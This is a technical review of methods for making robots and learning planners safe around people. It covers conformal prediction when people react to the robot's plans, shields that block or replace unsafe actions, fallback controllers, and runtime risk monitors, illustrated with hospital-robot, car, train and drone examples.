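A is the farthest the robot's path can move per unit change in its controls. The person's next position can shift by at most c for each metre the robot's position changes, and by at most d for each unit change in the robot's controls. An existing difference in the person's position can be multiplied by at most g at each step. T is the number of steps.

The next radius depends on the next plan, which in turn depends on the next radius. The planner can try different radii until it finds the smallest that satisfies the inequality. If the engineers also know how much the controls can change per metre of radius, they can multiply that number by β to get a single figure, κ. The inequality becomes

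next radius ≥ q + κ × |next radius − r|

where r is the current radius. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ) when q ≤ r

(q − κr) / (1 − κ) when q > r

In one of the paper's tests, κ was 0.6, the starting radius was 8 metres and q was 1.31 metres. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres. Reducing the radius straight to 1.31 metres would have relied on recordings of how others behaved when the robot kept 8 metres away.

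After each round, with probability at least 1 − δ over the new recordings, the next plan violates the safety requirement with probability at most ε. The guarantee doesn't require the radius to have settled down. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove separately that the radius approaches a stable value if κ is below 1/3, such a value exists and the number of recordings per round keeps growing. Apart from sampling error, its distance from that value then shrinks each round by a factor of at most

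2κ / (1 − κ)

which is 0.67 for κ = 0.25. At κ = 0.6 the factor is 3, so the proof would allow the distance to triple. The corresponding factor for rounds in which the radius shrinks is 2κ / (1 + κ) = 0.75, which helps explain why the test with κ = 0.6 settled anyway.

### A car and a pedestrian, and six quadcopters

The first test simulated a car and a pedestrian for five seconds at a time. The pedestrian walked at 0.5 metres per second and moved away from the car, faster as the car got closer. By design, the predictor did not account for this reaction. The car had to stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian. The test used ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs per round.

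The radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 metres, so by the end the car kept 1.58 metres from each predicted position. The pedestrian stayed inside the tube at about the required 90% rate throughout, and the car's plan improved, mainly because the car could finish nearer its goal.

Recalibrating after each round without the allowance worked much worse. In the early rounds, the pedestrian almost never stayed inside the tube, and the share of paths that did recovered only once the radius stopped changing. A tube with a fixed radius of about 0.54 metres, based on data without interaction, also contained almost none of the paths. The simulated pedestrian always retreated from the car, so leaving the tube didn't necessarily cause a collision, but the guarantee no longer ruled one out.

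In the second test, one quadcopter flew among five others in a simulator, with 200 calibration flights per round. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 and then to about 1.02 by the fifth update. The quadcopter's score for progress towards its goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68, and the tubes contained the other aircraft more than 90% of the time.

No method caused a collision, even those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions and barely changed their behaviour when the plan changed. The test therefore shows that the method can reduce an overcautious radius, but not that the allowance prevents crashes.

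The test's guarantee also applies only to each aircraft separately. The test calculated a radius for each of the five aircraft and used the largest for all of them. Each aircraft then leaves its tube with probability at most 0.1, but the chance that at least one leaves could be as high as 0.5. To keep that chance to at most 0.1, the engineers would have to score each flight by the largest error of any aircraft.

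### What the method takes for granted

The method needs a starting radius that is known to be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing a very large one. That works for a quadcopter in open space, but in a hospital corridor a radius of 2 metres may leave no room to pass. The robot could start parked, but the first plan that moves it would then be a large change and need a large allowance.

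The limit on people's reactions is harder to justify. Suppose a nurse crosses in front of the robot if it is more than three seconds away and otherwise waits. A tiny increase in the robot's speed can change her decision and shift her path by several metres, and no finite β covers such a jump. Even the simulated pedestrian breaks the assumption if the car may come arbitrarily close, because the direction of retreat flips when the pedestrian switches sides of the car.

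A valid β can also be too large to use. For the simulated car and pedestrian, if they always stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the figures are roughly A = 5, c = 0.076, d = 0, g = 1.076 and T = 50, which give

β ≈ 0.076 × 5 × 500 ≈ 190

Changing the car's velocity by 0.1 metres per second would then add 19 metres to the radius, although the pedestrian's reaction could shift their path by at most about 10 metres in five seconds.

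Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious, and they suggest estimating β from data instead. The engineers run the planner with several different radii and measure how far people's paths move. This estimate may be too low, and the engineers must add the probability of that to δ. The estimate may also miss how abruptly the nurse's decision changes if it flips between two of the radii they tried.

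Finally, the robot has to carry out each plan many times while people's habits stay the same. At 100 deliveries a day, 1,000 runs take ten days and 20 rounds take more than six months. Over that time nurses get used to the robot, so their behaviour changes even when the plan doesn't. The robot also collects its data at the full risk limit, so with ε = 0.1, up to 100 of the 1,000 runs in each round may violate the safety requirement. And δ applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.05 and fresh data each time, the chance that at least one of 19 updates produces too small a radius could be as high as 62%.

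Engineers can more easily justify a limit on reactions for machines whose software they wrote. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the same idea to teams of robots. It also calculates one score per mission rather than per robot, so the method allows errors within a team to depend on each other as long as the missions are independent.

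In one of their simulations, three light and three heavy drones shared a load, and each type had its own margin for error, the difference between the intended and actual force. From the drones' control equations, the team calculated that each newton of change in the margins could raise the error by at most 0.106 newtons for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. Every change they measured was below these limits. After five rounds of 500 missions, the light drones' margin had fallen from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons, while the heavy drones' margin was almost unchanged at 1.48. The errors stayed within the margins in 99.93% of missions for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. This success doesn't carry over to the hospital corridor, because the calculation relies on control equations and nobody can write those down for a nurse.

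### Recalibrating until the behaviour settles

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses repeated recalibration instead of an allowance for reactions. The robot starts with a radius of zero, records how others behave, recalibrates and repeats. To avoid sudden changes, it sets each radius to a weighted average of the previous one and the newly calculated one. The guarantee applies once the process reaches a fixed point, where using the radius produces the same behaviour it was calculated from.

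They prove that the process reaches the fixed point if each change in the radius leads to a sufficiently smaller change in the next round. Suppose a change of 1 metre in the radius changes people's behaviour enough to move the next calculated radius by at most 0.5 metres. The following change is then at most 0.25 metres, and the changes shrink towards zero. If the factor were 1 or more instead of 0.5, the radius might keep moving back and forth. The guarantee doesn't cover the rounds before the fixed point. In their simulations, a vehicle with a radius of zero collided in 43% of runs with one other vehicle, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a ward.

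The table compares calibrating once on 1,000 runs with recalibrating over four rounds of 250. The third version also retrained the predictor in each round.

| Test and method | Runs with a collision | Positions outside the region | Reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| two vehicles, calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| two vehicles, recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| two vehicles, recalibrated and retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
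| three vehicles, calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| three vehicles, recalibrated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| three vehicles, recalibrated and retrained | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The limit on positions outside the region was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three. Calibrating once made the region far too large with two vehicles, so they sometimes blocked each other permanently, and far too small with three. An engineer who ignores reactions therefore can't tell in which direction the guarantee will be wrong. The collision figures for two vehicles represent zero, one and three collisions in 200 test runs, which is too few to rank the methods.

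With three vehicles, the miss rate under recalibration alone slightly exceeded the 10% limit. This is consistent with the guarantee from 250 runs, which is a miss rate of at most about 15% with 99% confidence. The larger problem is that the radius started changing again when Binny and Dixit continued beyond four rounds. They conclude that the fixed point was unstable. Their program stops when the radius barely changes from one round to the next, so it will also stop when the radius has only paused.

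The two iterative methods therefore suit different situations. If the engineers can justify a limit on how much people react to the plan, the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues gives a guarantee for every round. If they can't, but have a realistic simulator, they can recalibrate there, where collisions do no harm, and hope the behaviour settles. The result then depends on the simulated people reacting as real ones do.

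### Limiting how far the policy may move

A robot that already varies its behaviour has another option, because its records show how people react to each action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. Suppose the hospital robot passes nurses slowly on 90% of trips and fast on 10%, choosing at random. Slow passes cause a complaint 0.5% of the time and fast ones 4% of the time. If the robot passes fast on a share f of trips, the complaint rate is

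0.005 × (1 − f) + 0.04 × f

With a limit of 2%, f can rise to about 0.43, or 4.3 times its old value. The method calculates such a ratio from the records, adjusts it for limited data, and prevents the new policy from choosing any action more often than the ratio allows.

This method allows people to react to the robot, provided they react to each action as they did before. It assumes the environment is otherwise stationary, which would be false if nurses became less tolerant as fast passes became common. It can't approve an action that the safe policy never takes. Its guarantee limits the average loss. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical questions and molecule design, not on robots among people.

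### Adjusting the radius after every prediction

Adaptive conformal methods don't need exchangeability. They change the radius during operation, according to whether the last prediction region contained the person. In a simple version,

new radius = old radius + s × (m − ε)

where s is a step size and m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With s = 0.2 metres and ε = 0.05, the radius grows by 0.19 metres after a miss and shrinks by 0.01 metres after a success. It stays level on average if one prediction in 20 misses.

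Adding up all the changes over n predictions gives

share of misses − ε = (final radius − first radius) / (s × n)

If the radius never moves by more than 3 metres, the share of misses after 10,000 predictions is within 3 / 2,000 = 0.0015 of the target. This bound holds even if people react to the robot, because the calculation doesn't depend on why a prediction missed.

The weakness is that the misses can come at the worst time. At ten predictions a second, 10,000 predictions take about 17 minutes, and a 5% error rate allows 500 misses. All 500 could fall in a 50-second period when nurses are running to an emergency. A useless rule could also meet the target by using an enormous radius for 19 of every 20 predictions and a radius of zero for the other one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) note that adaptive methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for the controller that uses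 them.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) narrows the gap by combining an adaptive radius with an upper limit calibrated on complete past runs. Its theorem bounds the share of time steps with too large an error in a new run from the same source, and the bound holds with a stated probability. The bound includes a term for the time the radius needs to adapt. With a target of 0.05 and an adaptation rate of 0.05, this term is 20 divided by the number of steps. It adds 0.02 in a run of 1,000 steps but 0.4 in a run of 50, so the bound is loose for short encounters. Even in a long run, too large an error at a single step can cause a collision.

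Predicting several seconds ahead adds a further delay, because the planner can't check a prediction until those seconds have passed. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) handles this by using the errors over the most recent stretch to set the margin for the next one. Its guarantees for both the margin and the controller's safety are asymptotic, meaning they describe the average over an ever longer run. For the hospital, an adaptive radius is a reasonable way to keep the robot from being too cautious or too aggressive from week to week, but it can't guarantee anything about the next delivery.

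### Environments that shift for other reasons

People also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as visiting hours. If the planner can observe the cause, it can adjust before the first miss. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, indicates how people are behaving. They train a generative model on prediction errors from several environments. During operation, the planner measures the quantity, generates artificial errors to match it, and uses them as calibration data.

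Artificial errors may differ from real ones, so the planner enlarges the radius. Under the measure of difference used in the tests, it does this by adding a distance. For example, if every artificial error can be paired with a real one that differs by at most 0.2 metres, the planner adds 0.2 metres. The guarantee then holds for the current environment and does not depend on a long-run average.

The team simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. They trained the model on five environments and tested the planner on those and five unseen ones, with ε = 0.1. They measured how fast the other agents moved sideways. When the vehicle planned once and didn't correct its course, calibration data from a single environment led to frequent safety violations, and artificial data without the extra distance led to some. With the extra distance, the regions met the 90% target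 in all ten environments and there were almost no safety violations. Continual re-planning prevented many collisions even when the regions were too small, so a low collision rate doesn't show that a region is valid.

The extra distance is the hardest part to justify. Rahaman and colleagues estimate it from a few real recordings in the new environment or, if there are none, from the most similar environments they have seen. The unseen environments in their tests lay between or just beyond the training environments, where this kind of estimate works best, but a fire drill is not close to anything in the data. Speed is also a concern, because each planning step with 500 to 1,000 artificial errors took up to half a second, while the simulated vehicle moved in steps of an eighth of a second.

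Rahaman and colleagues leave people's reactions to the planner for future work. If visiting hours fill the corridor and the robot slows down in response, the visitors' reaction to the slower robot is a second shift, and measuring crowding in the corridor won't reveal it.

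## Blocking or replacing unsafe actions

A prediction region helps a planner keep away from people only if the planner uses it correctly. Many planners are neural networks trained by trial and error, and nobody can prove much about what they will do. A shield checks each action before the system carries it out, so engineers can provide a guarantee even for these planners by proving only that the shield works.

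*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the planner's proposed choice, and returns the choice the system carries out, which is either the proposed one or a replacement. A choice can be random, such as "take the lift with probability 0.7". The history also records these probabilities, because a planner that takes a risky action with probability 0.1 has taken less risk than one that always takes it.

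*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "post-shield" for a shield that checks the action the planner has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A pre-shield instead gives the planner a list of allowed actions before it chooses. That leaves the final decision to the planner, but some learning algorithms can't take such a list as input. A post-shield is easier to attach, but if the planner is still learning, the engineers must credit each reward to the action the system actually took. Otherwise, the planner will credit the reward to the action it chose, even when the shield replaced that action.

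### Staying out of dead ends

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for planners that learn and must never reach a bad state. One of their examples is a car driving towards a cliff. Blocking the last action before the edge is useless because the car can no longer stop, so the shield has to keep the car out of every state from which the fall is unavoidable.

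A program finds these states by working backwards from the bad ones. Suppose the hospital robot is heading for a staircase. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, up to a maximum of 3, and then it moves that many cells. At speed 3 with one free cell ahead, the robot goes over the edge even if it brakes, because it still moves 2 cells, so the program marks this state as dangerous. It also marks speed 2 with no free cells. On the second pass it marks speed 3 with two free cells, because braking from there leads to speed 2 with none. The third pass adds no new states, so the calculation stops.

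The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a dangerous state. At speed 2 with four free cells, it lets the robot brake or keep its speed but not speed up, because speeding up would leave the robot at speed 3 with one free cell.

This rule uses only the current state, yet it keeps the robot safe forever. Every unmarked state has at least one action that avoids the marked states, since otherwise the program would have marked it. A robot that starts in an unmarked state therefore always has an allowed action, and every allowed action leads to an unmarked state. The shield blocks only the actions it must, because after a blocked action, no later choice of actions could guarantee that the robot won't fall.

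Könighofer and colleagues model other parties as an opponent. A state is then dangerous if, whatever the system does, the opponent can respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state. For example, if a wet floor can add one cell to any move, the robot at speed 3 needs five free cells instead of three. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, and current methods can handle billions of states.

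### When every action carries some risk

An absolute shield would keep the hospital robot on the ward, because the lift and the ramp can both ruin a sample. For such cases, Heck and colleagues use a shield that allows only actions that keep the total risk as low as possible. The robot could then request the lift, with a total risk of 0.022, but could not take the ramp, even though its risk of 0.04 is within the hospital's limit of 0.05.

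*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed shields that tolerate some risk. The common kind works one step at a time. It calculates the risk of the proposed action, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, and divides this by the lowest risk achievable from the current state. If the ratio is too high, it blocks the action.

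Heck and colleagues use a small example to show that such a one-step shield can break the overall limit. A system takes three steps. At each of the first two, the planner can choose a cautious action without risk or a risky action that fails with probability 0.1. The third step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the planner does. With a risk limit of ε = 0.2, the planner can afford one risky action but not two:

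one risky action: 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

two risky actions: 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

At both steps, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19, a ratio of 1.9. A shield that allows ratios up to 2 allows both risky actions and breaks the limit, while one that allows ratios only up to 1.5 blocks both, even though the planner could take one and stay within the limit. No setting allows exactly one, because the right decision at the second step depends on what happened at the first, which the one-step shield doesn't take into account.

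The error grows with the number of steps. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the probability of failure over four steps must not exceed 0.1, and each risky action fails with probability 0.1. At each step, a shield could allow a risky action because the planner can avoid risk from then on. A planner that takes a risky action at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

### Why no shield can be perfect

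A shield with memory can solve the three-step example, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory isn't enough in general. Their proof uses a risk limit of 0.5. A fair coin toss sends the system left or right, and each side has a safe action and one that certainly leads to failure.

A planner that would choose the bad action on only one side, left or right, is safe because it fails with probability 0.5. A planner that would choose it on both sides always fails.

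The shield must block the bad action on at least one of the two sides the coin can send the system to, since otherwise the reckless planner would always fail. But blocking it on either side interferes with the safe planner that proposes the bad action only on that side. Therefore no shield can keep every planner within the limit and leave every safe planner alone.

The conflict arises because the limit applies to both sides of the coin toss together, while the shield observes only the side that came up. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0 there is no conflict, because a safe planner can't choose the bad action on either side.

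### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield must therefore assume something about the situations it doesn't observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the planner would have acted as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk the planner has taken so far, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it. In the three-step example, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, which leaves an allowance of 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.09. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it.

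The pessimistic shield assumes that the planner would have acted as dangerously as possible, with a total risk of 0.271. The planner must reduce this total by at least 0.071 before the shield allows any risky action. A cautious first step lowers it by 0.081, so the shield blocks a risky action at the first step and allows one at the second. In this example, both shields allow exactly one risky action.

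In the coin example, the optimistic shield allows the bad action on either side because each use adds a risk of 0.5, which is within the limit. As a result, the reckless planner always fails. The pessimistic shield blocks the bad action on both sides, so no planner ever fails, even though the hospital would have accepted a risk of 0.5. In general, the optimistic shield never blocks a safe planner but can let the risk exceed the limit, while the pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the limit but can block safe planners.

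A saturated shield lies between these extremes. It guarantees the limit, but would no longer do so if it allowed any further policy. In the coin example, one saturated shield allows the bad action only on the left, another allows it only on the right, and a third allows it on each side with probability at most 0.5. Somebody has to choose between them, and the best choice depends on which risks are most useful to the planner.

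### Building a shield while the system runs

Heck and colleagues base that choice on the planner's behaviour. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and records what the planner proposes. After each episode, it tries adding each recorded proposal to the list of allowed choices. It calculates the risk of the worst policy that the longer list would allow, and keeps the addition only if that risk is within the limit. Over many episodes, the shield approaches a saturated one.

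The shield has to wait until an episode ends before it uses an addition. If it could approve proposals immediately, it would approve the bad action on the left after a left toss and the bad action on the right after a right toss. Each approval would be acceptable alone, but the reckless planner would fail every time.

The team tested the shields on four simulated tasks with a planner that ignored safety. For a limit of 0.2, the table shows the planner's risk and the share of its choices that each shield allowed. The one-step shield in the table limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. The lowest achievable risk was zero in all four tasks, so the version that limits the ratio blocked every risky choice.

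| Task | No shield | Safest actions only | One-step shield (difference) | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0 (2% allowed) | 0.125 (74%) | 0.125 (94%) |
| power management | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.062 (87%) |
| drone delivery, small | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| drone delivery, large | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) |

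The one-step shield that limits the difference broke the overall limit in two tasks because it blocked nothing. It did better than the online shield in the large drone task, but an engineer couldn't have known that in advance. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as allowing only the safest actions.

The online shield performed 700 to 1,800 checks per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the strictest shield. It also needed up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases, a version built in advance from recorded behaviour came close to its best performance after 40,000 steps.

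Because the online shield approves choices only for the exact history in which the planner proposed them, it suits planners that tend to repeat the same choices. In the small drone task, it allowed 72% of a random planner's choices, no more than the strictest shield did. A version that ignores history allowed 81% within the same limit, but in the other drone task it did no better than the strictest shield.

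### Letting the planner declare its risks

The impossibility proof applies to shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) requires the planner to also provide a risk budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget.

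In the coin example, the planner starts with a budget of 0.5. A planner that takes the bad action only on the left declares a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right, which averages 0.5. The opposite declaration is also acceptable. The reckless planner would need a budget of 1 on both sides, which the shield rejects before the toss. The shield therefore doesn't block any action of a safe planner that declares its budgets correctly.

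The method also works when the engineers know the probabilities only as intervals. It extends *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which requires known safety dynamics, by using the worst-case probabilities of a robust MDP. If the chance of going left is between 0.4 and 0.6, a planner that declares a budget of 0 for the right can declare at most 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83 for the left, and may take the bad action there with at most that probability.

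In tests on simulated tasks, shields built from point estimates often broke the limit when samples were few. The robust shields kept to it, but with little data they were very restrictive, and sometimes the intervals were so wide that no shield existed. The team measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, so most of the confidence in the robust shields comes from the proof. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the team collected them in a simulator.

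### Switching to a trusted fallback

Engineers have long used a related arrangement to get a guarantee from a controller they don't trust. They pair it with a simpler, trusted fallback controller and write a rule for when to switch to it. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture, and aviation engineers call it run-time assurance. In some F-16 fighters, for example, the pilot is the untrusted controller, and a fallback system pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted.

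The fallback must still be safe at the moment of switching, so the rule has to look ahead by at least one decision. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. Its speed is v, it can accelerate at A or brake at B, and its controller makes a decision every T seconds. The train may accelerate only if

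vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B) ≤ distance left

The left side is the stopping distance from the RSS formula, with the time between decisions in place of the response time. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second, T is 1 second, and A and B are both 1 metre per second squared. The stopping distance is then 20 + 0.5 + 220.5 = 241 metres. A simpler rule might check only whether the train could stop if it braked now, which takes 200 metres. With 210 metres left, that rule would let the train accelerate. One second later, the train would have 189.5 metres left and need 220.5 to stop.

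The train has the track to itself, but on a road, whether a car can stop safely can depend on another driver. Suppose an automated car is driving at 20 metres per second, and its fallback is to brake at 8 metres per second squared, which stops it within 25 metres. A van follows 30 metres behind at the same speed and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the van's driver reacts within 0.5 seconds, the van needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop and has 30 + 25 = 55 metres available. If the driver is looking at a phone and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the van needs 70 metres and hits the car at about 44 km/h.

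If the car instead braked at 4 metres per second squared, it would stop after 50 metres, and even the distracted driver would stop 10 metres behind it. But the car would need 50 metres of clear road ahead instead of 25, so it would have to switch to the fallback earlier. If a child steps out 40 metres ahead, neither way of braking protects everybody. To avoid that situation, the car would have to slow down gradually as soon as the van gets too close.

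Engineers can't call a fallback safe without stating what they assume about the people around it. The driverless taxis that stopped at dark traffic lights in San Francisco were following a cautious rule, but some blocked streets that were already jammed. A shield also needs at least one safe action in every state the system can reach. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this property realizability and gives a way to verify it before the system runs, including for shields with memory.

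### Shields that adapt

A shield built on cautious assumptions can loosen as the system learns more. In another version of the train example, Feng and colleagues assume that the real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The braking that the shield can count on is

(lowest plausible θ) × B − (highest plausible φ)

Suppose B = 1 and the engineers initially know only that θ is at least 0.7 and φ is at most 0.2. Guaranteed braking is then 0.5 metres per second squared, so at 20 metres per second the shield must allow 400 metres for stopping. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9 and cut the upper bound on φ to 0.05, guaranteed braking rises to 0.85 metres per second squared and the stopping distance falls to 235 metres. The method requires a proof that better knowledge can never make a safe state unsafe.

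These bounds can only become tighter, because the method assumes that θ and φ never change. If the train learns them on dry rails and it then rains, the shield's bounds will still reflect dry-weather braking. Another version handles tracks whose slope varies by loosening the bound as the train moves away from where it last took a measurement. This version requires a known limit on how quickly the slope can change.

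When transition probabilities are unknown, a cautious shield can prevent the system from collecting the data needed to relax the shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from an untried one. Its method therefore lets the system choose any action, including blocked ones, on about 5% of steps. This improves the data but gives up the guarantee during learning.

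The results were mixed. In a task that involved steering near a gravity well, 99% of episodes were unsafe without a shield and about 4% with one. In another task, an aircraft had to keep its distance from another that changed altitude at random. Learning the other aircraft's behaviour took more data than learning about fixed obstacles, and about 8% of the final episodes were unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The shield had rated a mediocre route as relatively safe because the system had learned it well, and then kept the system on that route.

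How far the shield looks ahead can matter even more. In one task, the system chose between two 100-step roads, and the more rewarding one had a delayed risk. Shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the system take that road, and 40% of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe when the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) report that shields without a complete model typically look only one or a few steps ahead. Their shield learns to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. This made training considerably safer, but the learned estimate doesn't prove that a sequence is safe. The stricter method in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) accepts an updated shield only after it passes a test on data not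 used to build it.

Requirements can also change during operation, and some require progress. A shield that only forbids actions can't enforce these, because a robot could satisfy it by staying parked. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that also make a system eventually do something, such as return to its charger. The shield raises the probability of actions that lead towards the goal, and an operator can strengthen this effect when the battery is low. The shield can adapt to a broken motor or a new requirement during operation, and it requires information only about which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. But it doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach the goal by a deadline, so the battery could still run out on the way.

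### What a shield assumes about others

Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee is relative to its model of the world. In the three-step example, a shield that allows one risky action keeps the total risk at 0.19 under its model. If other people in the corridor raise the probability of each failure from 0.1 to 0.15, the shield would still allow the same actions, but the real risk would be 1 − 0.85² ≈ 0.28, above the limit of 0.2.

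Engineers can model another party as an opponent or give its actions probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the first option with a risk limit of zero. Because the shield accounts for the worst actions the other party could take, the planner can focus on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid the other party. As with the stochastic games discussed earlier, this approach protects only against actions that the model includes. It can also be too strict. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision if other aircraft behave very irregularly.

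In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) uses both options for simulated cars. The probabilistic shield, for automated parking, contains a model of how pedestrians move, so its risk figures are only as accurate as that model. The thesis also develops shields that handle late observations. If the hospital robot's information about a nurse is half a second old and she walks at up to 2 metres per second, the shield must allow for her being anywhere within a metre of where the robot last detected her.

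If the other party has a shield too, each shield's model has to allow for the other's replacements. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and in each shield's model the other robot keeps going straight. Both shields replace "straight" with "move to the east wall", which is safe according to each model, but the robots collide at the wall.

Engineers who control all the robots can avoid this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each shield assumes only behaviour that the other shields enforce. In a line of three robots, the first robot's shield could prevent it from reversing or braking harder than 2 metres per second squared. The second robot's shield relies on those limits to keep its distance and enforces the same limits for the third. Modelling only neighbouring robots together also saves computation. If each robot has 1,000 states, a joint model of all three has a billion,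 while a model of two neighbours has a million.

The promises must not depend on each other in a circle, and they cover only what the shields control. If a nurse pulls the first robot backwards, its shield can't enforce the promise, so the second robot's guarantee no longer holds.

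## Monitoring risk and checking that the assumptions still hold

When a nurse does something that a shield's model leaves out, the shield keeps approving actions as if she hadn't done it. A monitor can sometimes detect such problems in time to warn a person or trigger the fallback. A risk monitor estimates how likely the system is to violate a requirement soon, assuming the model is right, while a model-fit monitor tests whether the model still matches what happens.

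The hospital robot needs both a risk monitor and a model-fit monitor. Under its original model, the lift policy fails on 2.2% of trips. After the lift service deteriorates, the true failure rate is 7.6%, but a risk monitor that uses the old model still reports 2.2%. A model-fit monitor can detect that the model is out of date, but it can't warn that the current trip has become dangerous.

### Estimating risk from partial observations

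A risk monitor often can't observe the state that determines the risk. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated aircraft approaching a runway while vehicles cross it. The cameras give only the vehicles' rough positions, and the monitor has to decide whether the aircraft should abort the landing.

A hidden Markov model describes the system as a Markov chain whose states the monitor can't see, together with the probability of each observation in each state. The model gives its transition probabilities only as intervals, as in an interval MDP, so it defines a set of possible models. The monitor reports the highest risk, given the observations so far, under any model in the set.

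The paper's smallest example has three states. The first produces a blue observation, and the other two produce an orange one. The third state is the violation. The highest possible risk one step ahead is 0.3 in the first state, 0 in the second and 1 in the third.

In hospital terms, blue could mean that the robot's camera sees a nurse, and orange that it doesn't. If she has disappeared, she is either in a side room, which is harmless, or behind a blind corner in the robot's path. Suppose that at each step she moves from view into the side room with probability 0.5 to 0.8 and behind the corner with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and otherwise stays in view. The camera sees her once and then loses her. The probability that she is behind the corner is

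P(corner) / (P(corner) + P(side room))

This is highest when the corner has its upper limit and the side room its lower one:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375

The result is above 0.3 because her disappearance rules out her still being in view. Using the midpoints of the intervals gives 0.2 / 0.85 ≈ 0.24. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.3 would therefore sound the alarm if it used the intervals but not the midpoints.

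For longer sequences of observations, the program copies the states once for each observation and lets nature choose the probabilities, as in a robust MDP. Computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence.

The lowest risk consistent with the nurse's disappearance is 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11. Skurka and colleagues use the gap between the highest and lowest risk to decide where they need more data. If the average gap is too wide, their program simulates more runs through the situations with wide gaps. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor while exploring about two thirds as many states.

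### How well the interval monitor works

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with two that learn directly from recorded observations, without a model of the states. One was a regression and the other a neural network combined with conformal prediction. They benchmarked all three against an ideal monitor that is given the true probabilities. Even the ideal monitor makes mistakes, because it too has access only to the observations.

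In nearly all the tests, the interval monitor missed fewer violations than the ideal one at every alarm threshold, because it overestimates risk and so raises more alarms. Only slightly more of its alarms were false. The other two monitors were much less accurate. Skurka and colleagues say conformal prediction did poorly because it was designed for systems without randomness.

They also tested a hidden Markov model with single estimates in place of intervals. In a task with two robots, it underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, though usually only slightly. The errors were larger in a system they designed so that runs almost never enter some regions. The single estimates for those regions were based on only a few samples, and the monitor using them sometimes rated a high risk as low. The interval monitor had wide intervals there, so it erred toward overestimating the risk.

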